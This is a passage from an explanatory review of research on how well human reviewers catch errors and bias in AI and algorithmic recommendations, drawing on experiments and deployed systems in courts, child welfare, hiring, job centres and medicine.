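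Reviewers increasingly have to check answers they could not have produced themselves. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a person, or a weaker, trusted model, to judge the work of a more capable system. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone.

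Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.6). Accuracy was highest when they had sent none. The researchers suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. If they are right, the pairs did well without anybody detecting the model's mistakes. The method would also stop working as models improved, because people would know better than the model on fewer and fewer questions.

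In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer hard two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who used it were right 69% of the time. Another group also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score alone.

The main experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew. For each question, participants read a long answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online. GPT-4 also gave half of them further questions to look into, whose answers could show whether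 its argument was sound.

The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who has read a convincing argument for one answer may look for evidence that fits it.

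This is a problem for the usual advice to check an AI's answer against other sources. A caseworker who reads the draft refusal before opening the file may look for facts that justify a refusal. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and a model from 2023, not more elaborate methods such as a debate over several rounds between two models. They say little can be concluded from their findings about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

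### How far the results apply to real work

The planted errors were far more frequent than errors in most working systems. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Of the emissions figures that Beck and colleagues used to score people, 57% were wrong. Every teacher saw a wrong mark. At the benefits office, the error rate is 4%. Because of the prevalence effect, both the detection rates and the false-correction rates in these experiments may be higher than in real work.

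Researchers may plant errors that are easier or harder to see than real ones. The X-ray, fact-checking and freelancer experiments avoided this weakness by using errors that working models had actually made in their predictions or answers.

The stakes were also low. No patient's treatment depended on the mammogram readings or the heart sounds, Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 for the whole task, and each teacher's survey earned 50 cents for charity. People might be more careful when a mistake could lose someone their income. In the X-ray experiment, however, the radiologists were about as accurate as the hospital staff who originally read the same images for real patients, so carelessness probably doesn't explain how they used the AI. Real work also involves interruptions, queues and tiredness, which an experiment in a quiet room leaves out.

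Participants usually had less information than a reviewer would have at work. Doctors listening to recorded heart sounds could not examine the patient, whereas a caseworker can phone the claimant. The teachers had an easier task than usual, because the list told them which answers were correct. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

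Large trials in routine care can have more favourable results. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image. This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, because a doctor who follows most of a system's wrong suggestions may still find more cancers with it if wrong suggestions are rare and the right ones point out tumours she would have missed.

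The experiments were also short. Beck and colleagues' participants checked only ten tables, and the researchers acknowledge that fatigue might have changed the results of a longer task. The largest workload in any of these experiments was 240 readings over four sessions, completed by each of 33 radiologists in the X-ray study. A caseworker who signs forty letters a day sees about 9,000 drafts a year, around 360 of them wrong, and has time to form habits that would not show up in a single session.

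## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased outputs

A reviewer can correct many of a model's errors and still leave its bias in place. If caseworkers correct 60% of the benefits model's errors in every group, the error rate falls from 8% to 3.2% for claimants who write in a second language and from 3% to 1.2% for everyone else. The first group is still 2.7 times as likely to get a wrong decision. To bring both groups to 1.2%, caseworkers would have to catch 85% of the errors that affect second-language claimants. If they caught only 40% of those errors and still caught 60% of the rest, second-language claimants would have an error rate of 4.8%, four times everyone else's, so review would have increased the ratio between the groups while reducing errors in both.

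Researchers can compare the choices people make with and without a model's advice to find out whether people remove the model's bias, pass it on or add their own.

### Risk scores and the defendant's race

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how a risk score like those from COMPAS changes people's predictions about defendants. They built a model from the records of defendants released before trial, leaving out race and gender. They then recruited 554 members of the public online. Each read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant, if released, would be arrested or fail to appear in court. The profiles gave the defendant's race, gender, age, alleged offence and criminal record, and some participants also saw the model's estimate. All participants could earn up to $2 extra for accuracy.

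Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant had broken the terms of release and 0 otherwise. People predicted better with the model's estimate than without it, but they would have done better still by copying it. The average score was 0.756 for people without the estimate, 0.786 for people with it and 0.807 for the model alone. The false-positive rates were 17.7%, 14.8% and 10.1%, respectively.

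To see whether the defendant's race mattered, the researchers measured how far the score pulled people away from what they would otherwise have said:

influence = (average prediction with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it)

The model's influence is the share of the gap between people's unaided estimate and the model's that closes when people see the model's estimate. If people alone estimate a 30% risk, the model estimates 50%, and people who see the model's estimate say 42%, the influence is 0.6. When the model's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about 0.6 for both black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, so people were more willing to accept a higher risk estimate for black defendants.

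The effect was small in absolute terms. In those cases the score raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The difference was statistically significant when Green and Chen treated every prediction separately, but not when they compared averages for each defendant.

Participants also went above the model's estimate in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these increases. Participants added risk for prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the black defendants, although the model had already accounted for most of this record. A reviewer can therefore add a racial disparity by counting the same facts twice, even if they treat people with identical records the same way.

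The score still lowered the false-positive rate for both races, by a similar share of the possible improvement. Participants could not tell how fair the score was, as their ratings had no relation to the gap in false-positive rates among the 25 defendants they had seen.

### Choosing candidates with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) deliberately built racial bias into the AI's advice. They had 528 people in the United States screen applicants for 16 jobs, eight high-status (such as computer systems analyst) and eight low-status (such as housekeeper). Each time, participants saw two white men and two men from one other group (black, Asian or Hispanic), all similarly qualified, and a fifth candidate who was plainly unqualified. They had four minutes to pick three, so anyone who avoided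 the unqualified candidate had to favour one group.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. With moderate bias, the AI either showed the average preference for white candidates that they had measured in three real models or reversed that preference. With severe bias, it recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | High-status jobs: people favour white candidates | Low-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: people favour white candidates |
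|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no significant racial preference when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the AI's advice was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When the advice was severely biased, they resisted it a little. Its influence on choices for high-status jobs, measured by Green and Chen's formula, was about 0.81 whichever group it favoured, so people removed roughly a fifth of the bias.

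The candidates were equally good, so the CVs gave people no reason to reject the AI's recommendation, and those in a hurry could use it to break a tie. They might have resisted if the AI had passed over a clearly better candidate, but a biased model can do much of its harm in close cases like these.

Thinking poorly of the AI's advice did little to stop people from being influenced by it. Among people who called the recommendations poor, the chance of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* reports a similar result among recruiters, who judged a bad recommendation unreliable but seemed to let it influence their choice. That evidence is weaker because 36% of recruiters who saw no recommendation also chose the least suitable CV.

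### Professionals who knew the system could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done the sums, or how much money that applicant had returned.

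About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see when being a man had raised it.

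The professionals followed both models to the same limited extent. They chose the better-graded of two applicants only about 55% of the time, even when the model's overall grades for the two were two steps apart.

This weak influence was enough to change which gender the professionals favoured. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues had asked participants beforehand which applicants they preferred, and found that Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

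Most participants would have earned more by following either model completely, so those with the generic model had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

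### Warnings, and bias that remains after the AI is gone

People might also learn a biased model's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this in three experiments, the first with 175 students and the other two with 198 and 243 people recruited online. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified 60 tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether they had more dark or light cells. Each sample came with an AI label, which was always wrong for one kind of sample. Ten of the 60 samples were of that kind. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

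The bias here was a consistent error on one kind of sample, not a disadvantage for a group of people. The table shows how often participants misclassified those samples.

| Experiment | What participants were told about AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
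| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

People who never had the AI's advice found the task easy, so most of the errors in the other groups came from following that advice. Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not prevent these errors. In the first experiment, participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy made the most errors, even though they guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%.

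Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the AI's error rate protects people better than stating its accuracy. The group told the error rate did better on average, but the difference was not significant. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Afterwards, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI advice, while the warned group did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. This is at best suggestive evidence that warnings reduce the errors that persist after the AI is turned off.

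This carry-over could affect how an office measures bias, because caseworkers who decide a sample of claims without seeing the drafts may still reproduce biases they picked up from the model. The unaided phase immediately followed the assisted one, so these experiments cannot show how long the effect would last.

Warnings can also do harm when they are wrong. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

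### Bias training, explanations and feedback

Many employers use an implicit association test in their training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people pair words or pictures of different groups with ideas such as high or low status. In the Washington experiment, some participants took the test before screening candidates and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, such as a black candidate for a high-status job.

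Wilson and colleagues found that the order had a significant overall effect, but no comparison between individual groups was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. The test may simply have reminded people about stereotypes. The researchers do not report a significant change in how closely people followed the AI, so the training may shift people's own preferences without making them better at spotting a biased recommendation. If the model is fair, that shift could itself create a disparity.

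Explanations have done little to help reviewers correct biased outputs in these settings. The professionals in Italy and Germany followed the generic model as much as the fair one, even though they could see gender listed among the reasons for a grade. But everyone with a model got such explanations, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without them. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports a similar result for personnel selection, where the advice was wrong rather than biased.

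Neither hiring experiment showed participants how often they selected candidates from each group as they worked. Participants in the European interviews complained that they got no feedback on their own or the AI's performance. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias. A benefits office could show each caseworker how often she overturns refusals for second-language claimants and for others, but collecting enough cases for a reliable comparison would take months.

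### Anchoring, stereotypes and personal preferences

If people anchor on a recommendation, they should follow it about equally whichever group it favours. The Washington results for high-status jobs fit this prediction well. They would also fit if participants thought the AI knew better, or if they wanted to finish within four minutes, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it by giving participants predictions about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The study found no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and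 those from a human expert, so the problem is not limited to AI.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find the pattern. They ran the study shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that produced discriminatory results in childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public in other ways.

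Green and Chen's finding that higher scores had more influence for black defendants looks like selective acceptance. Some participants in the Washington experiment did the reverse. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar bias was easier to notice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 hiring experiment with German and Turkish candidates, supports this idea, since by Wilson and colleagues' account its participants relied less on recommendations they had noticed were biased.

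A reviewer's own preferences can produce what looks like selective acceptance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. But someone who prefers male applicants will often agree with a model that favours men even if she ignores it. Comparison with the professionals who had no AI is more informative. Personal preferences affected choices equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. The advice also affected choices, but it did not make people act on their preferences more than they would have without it.

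### Why the experiments disagree

Some studies have found that reviewers reduce a model's bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed an AI's suggested candidates removed much, but not all, of its bias. On a ratio where higher means fairer between men and women, the AI's suggestions scored at most 0.699, the recruiters' choices from those suggestions scored 0.791, and recruiters' manual searches scored 0.813.

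*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports a German hiring experiment in which AI recommendations intended to reduce discrimination made participants less likely to choose the recommended candidates of foreign origin. Participants who saw no recommendations already chose many such candidates, so there was little discrimination to correct. The researchers suspect that people were reacting against the algorithm.

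How much people rely on the advice probably depends on what else they have to go on. The Washington participants had little time, no stake in the result and four equally good candidates, whose clearest difference was the AI's recommendation. The European professionals had money at stake, experience of their own and applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and they mostly made up their own minds. A caseworker who has only the model's summary and a target for letters per hour would therefore probably rely on the model more than one who has the full file and time to read it.

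Reviewers who judge independently of a model reduce bias only if they are less biased than the model. In the Washington experiment, people chose evenly on their own, so ignoring the AI would have removed its bias. In Italy and Germany, professionals who ignored the fair model would have gone back to favouring women.

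## Human review in deployed systems

In a court or a welfare office, nobody may ever learn which decisions were wrong, so researchers can't count the errors that reviewers miss, as they can in an experiment with planted errors. They need another way to tell whether a reviewer was right to override the system, and their conclusions depend heavily on the method they choose.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

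Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The court can find out whether the defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants who have the same score and detains the other 20. Of the 80 released, 16 (20%) fail to appear. A researcher who assumes the same rate for the detained defendants could be wrong, because the judge may know things that the data leave out, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. The true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 20 would have failed to appear, to 36%, if all of them would have.

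A judge may also override a risk score because of a different aim rather than a mistaken prediction. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that sentencing judges also consider deterrence and what the offender deserves. A judge might give a teenager a short sentence while expecting him to reoffend. Researchers therefore often study bail, where some courts allow judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or commit a crime.

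### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge either released the defendant on a signed promise to return or required cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses the defendant's age and criminal record.

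Because the cases are split at random, both halves should contain about the same number of defendants who would behave if released without bail, even though nobody knows that number. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases. Without the advice, the judge releases 560 people who behave and 140 who don't. With it, the judge releases 605 who behave and 145 who don't. The judge has therefore required bail unnecessarily about 45 fewer times and made five more mistaken releases. Overall, the advice has prevented about 40 errors, although nobody can say which of the defendants on bail would have behaved without bail.

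In the trial, the tool's advice had no significant effect on the judge's error rate. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30.1% of cases without the advice and 24.5% with it. Always following the tool would probably have been worse, mainly because more people would have been required to post bail unnecessarily. The judge's freedom to disagree therefore seems to have protected defendants from overly harsh recommendations. But *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

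### Whether judges' overrides beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge who releases 95% of defendants will usually see more misconduct than one who releases 70%, even if both are equally good at picking whom to detain. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

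Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Among defendants with low scores, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. If they had instead assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

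An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used, but they used other facts differently. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

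Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the best tenth of judges because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. A court that wanted to let only those judges override the algorithm could therefore struggle to select them. A benefits office could face the same difficulty with far fewer decisions per caseworker to analyze.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) also casts doubt on the value of overrides. Judges who often followed release recommendations freed more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, but recidivism did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. If the groups saw similar defendants, the stricter judges' extra detentions did not improve public safety.

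Judges' overrides may also explain why risk scores have had so little effect. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider a score led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that using risk scores in Virginia sentencing produced no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. Judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests they had other aims. They were, for example, more lenient towards offenders with jobs and gave longer sentences to black offenders, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

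### When officials follow the machine

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show little sign of relying too much on risk scores. Other evidence suggests that this depends on the downsides of an override for the person who makes it.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges got a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who frees a defendant on the algorithm's advice, for instance, can point to that advice if the defendant commits a crime.

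Elections can instead push judges to follow an algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain, and that they returned to normal afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges more compliant without noticeably improving their decisions.

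Immigration detention provides the clearest case of officials continuing to follow a tool after its recommendations changed. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that in June 2017 the officers' risk tool stopped recommending release. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors then overruled more of the officers' decisions to release people, so an officer who disagreed with the tool also had to persuade a supervisor.

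### Screeners who saw past a faulty score

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records. The software also labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

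For a time, a technical fault made the software treat some records as empty, so screeners saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with the correct ones.

| What the screener saw | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| A score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
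| A "mandatory" label (all cases) | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |

If screeners had relied on the score alone, they would have treated the first two groups alike. The screeners also investigated cases that deserved the "mandatory" label at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was. In the flight simulator and mammogram experiments, by contrast, people often missed what the machine had failed to flag.

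Among the investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers later opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that the screeners had recognised real need, although nobody knows what visits to the families who were not investigated would have found.

Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They sent 57% of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory" for investigation, and there was no clear sign that they discounted inflated scores below the top range. Some of those families may have needed investigation anyway, so the 57% is not the rate at which screeners missed errors.

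The fault was also fairly easy to overcome because it affected only the score. Screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. Errors might be harder to catch if a model used the correct records but weighted them badly. Correcting individual cases also didn't necessarily reveal the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have discovered it if the software had displayed the information behind each score, but that they might also have trusted that display and stopped looking at the records.

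These screeners had learned the job before they had the software. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. Bainbridge's warning about operators who have never run the plant by hand may therefore also apply to screening.

### A trial that measured harm to children

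Grimon and Mills avoided much of the problem of unseen outcomes by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a family. Their trial covered 4,681 cases in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score predicting whether the child would end up in foster care. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

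Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children for whom the teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families and did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew attention to changes in a family's situation, and most of the benefit came in complicated cases.

The algorithm did not make decisions alone for any group of families, because that was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills calculated limits on how well it could have done. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

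This strongly supports keeping people in charge of such decisions, but it lends less support to having a caseworker sign a model's drafts, because the social workers never received a draft. They got one extra fact, discussed the case and reached their own decision.

### Screeners and racial disparity

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used the Allegheny records to examine racial disparity, and repeated their analysis after the county gave them corrected data. In Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, the shares of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, were:

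| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the software | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the software | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Software alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers reduced the racial gap in investigation rates by more than half compared with the software's decisions, partly because they investigated fewer children overall. The gap was also smaller in relative terms. Black children were 1.16 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the workers' decisions, and would have been 1.36 times as likely under the software's.

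The gap was almost the same before the workers had the software, so they may have limited the software's disparity mainly by continuing to decide much as they had before. Rittenhouse and her colleagues, in an article accepted in May 2026, find that introducing the software reduced racial gaps in both investigations and removals from home. The two results are compatible because the first compares workers using the software with the software alone, while the second compares them with workers who did not have it.

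Workers may narrow a racial gap in algorithmic decisions without thinking about race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener who considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to a family's present situation. If old records raise Black families' scores more often, ignoring those records reduces the disparity.

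A smaller gap does not prove that the workers chose the right families. In the original analysis, the software alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data, the workers were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also warn that the agency's own decisions affect whether a child later enters foster care, which is one of the outcomes the software predicts.

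### Job centres in Poland

Staff at Polish job centres had the legal power to override a computer system's decisions but almost never used it. Between 2014 and 2019, they asked each unemployed person a set of questions and entered the answers in the system. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the system scored each item from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign the person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile had the least chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there.

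Staff could change the profiles, but *AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) reports that staff questioned fewer than one in 100. The reasons included lack of time, a belief that the process was objective, and fear of trouble with supervisors if the computer turned out to be right. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, says the rules also made profiles hard to change.

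Nobody can calculate a detection rate for these clerks, because no later event shows which profile a person should have had. A low override rate could mean that the profiles were good, but staff evidently went along with results that many of them did not value. AlgorithmWatch cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change.

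An override rate can at least put an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If caseworkers in the benefits office changed fewer than 1% of drafts while 4% were wrong, they would be catching less than a quarter of the errors, even if every change corrected one.

### Breast screening and clinic notes

Missed errors in medicine often become apparent eventually, because an undetected cancer usually causes symptoms. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviewed, the AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and the usual two radiologists read only those scoring 10.

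| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In a trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of cancers that surfaced later did not rise. A person looked at every examination, and the AI's output determined which ones got a second reader. The trial measured the combined results of the radiologists and the AI, so it does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes.

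Checking AI-drafted clinic notes relies heavily on the doctor's memory. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service, where software listened to outpatient appointments and drafted the notes. Of the 43 staff who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, blood pressure readings and living arrangements.

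That figure refers to staff, not notes. The 100 clinicians in the trial used the software for 7,499 consultations, about 75 each. If 20 of the 43 respondents had each seen one false statement in 75 notes, the rate would be well under 1% of notes. The true rate is probably higher, because a fifth of those who reported hallucinations said they were frequent, and because respondents could not report false statements they had overlooked.

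The 58% figure in the paper's summary measures how much wording the drafts and final notes had in common, based on 21 pairs. The summary describes it as the share of outputs that clinicians accepted without modification, but it isn't the share of notes they left untouched. It also can't show how carefully anyone checked, because a doctor might change half the words to suit her style and leave a false allergy in place.

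One doctor told the researchers that "busy doctors don't check things" and worried that people would check less as they got used to the software. Another found a long passage in a note, could not remember whether the conversation had happened, and trusted the software. The same doctor said that checking could take as long as writing the note. A caseworker can reopen a payslip, but a doctor who has forgotten the conversation may have nothing to compare the draft with unless the system keeps a transcript.

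### What people say about checking

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025), 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees reviewed a fifth or less.

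These answers are hard to turn into rates of review. An employee who once pasted in an unchecked sentence and one who never checks anything could both be among the 66%. A manager answering for a whole company may know its policy better than what employees actually do. "Review" can mean comparing each figure with its source or glancing at the layout. People may also exaggerate how much they check to avoid embarrassment, and they cannot report mistakes they never noticed.

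Even honest professionals can misdescribe how they make decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A caseworker could likewise believe she checks every draft against the file when she mostly reads the model's summary.

### Why results differ from those in the laboratory

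People in experiments often followed wrong advice, whereas judges frequently reject it. The kind of task may explain part of this difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where a right answer already exists, such as identifying a fault in an aircraft, and distrust of algorithms in tasks that involve predicting what somebody will do. The benefits office deals with facts such as a claimant's income last March, so the experiments with emissions figures may be a better guide to its work than studies of bail.

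The quality of review also depends on whether reviewers have independent evidence. The Allegheny screeners could compare the score with a phone call and a database, while a person monitoring automated heart-sound diagnoses had only the recording. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, the reverse of what the screeners did. But extra information does not guarantee better decisions. The bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, but most used them badly. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes, and seldom asked the defendant anything.

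High stakes for the public don't reliably make reviewers more accurate, because reviewers also have their own interests to protect. The Polish clerks risked trouble by overriding the computer, and elected judges risked their seats by releasing the wrong person. Participants in experiments rarely face either pressure, so laboratory results may overstate how well review works in offices that penalise disagreement.

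Experience helps only if people can learn from it. The better bail judges had served about as long as the worse ones. A judge finds out when someone she released commits a crime, but never learns that someone she jailed would have behaved, so she mostly learns to be stricter. A caseworker learns to be more lenient, because appeals reveal some wrong refusals and almost no wrong grants. To give her both kinds of feedback, the office would have to pick finished claims at random, have somebody investigate them from scratch, and show her the results.

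## Cases in which review failed or was missing

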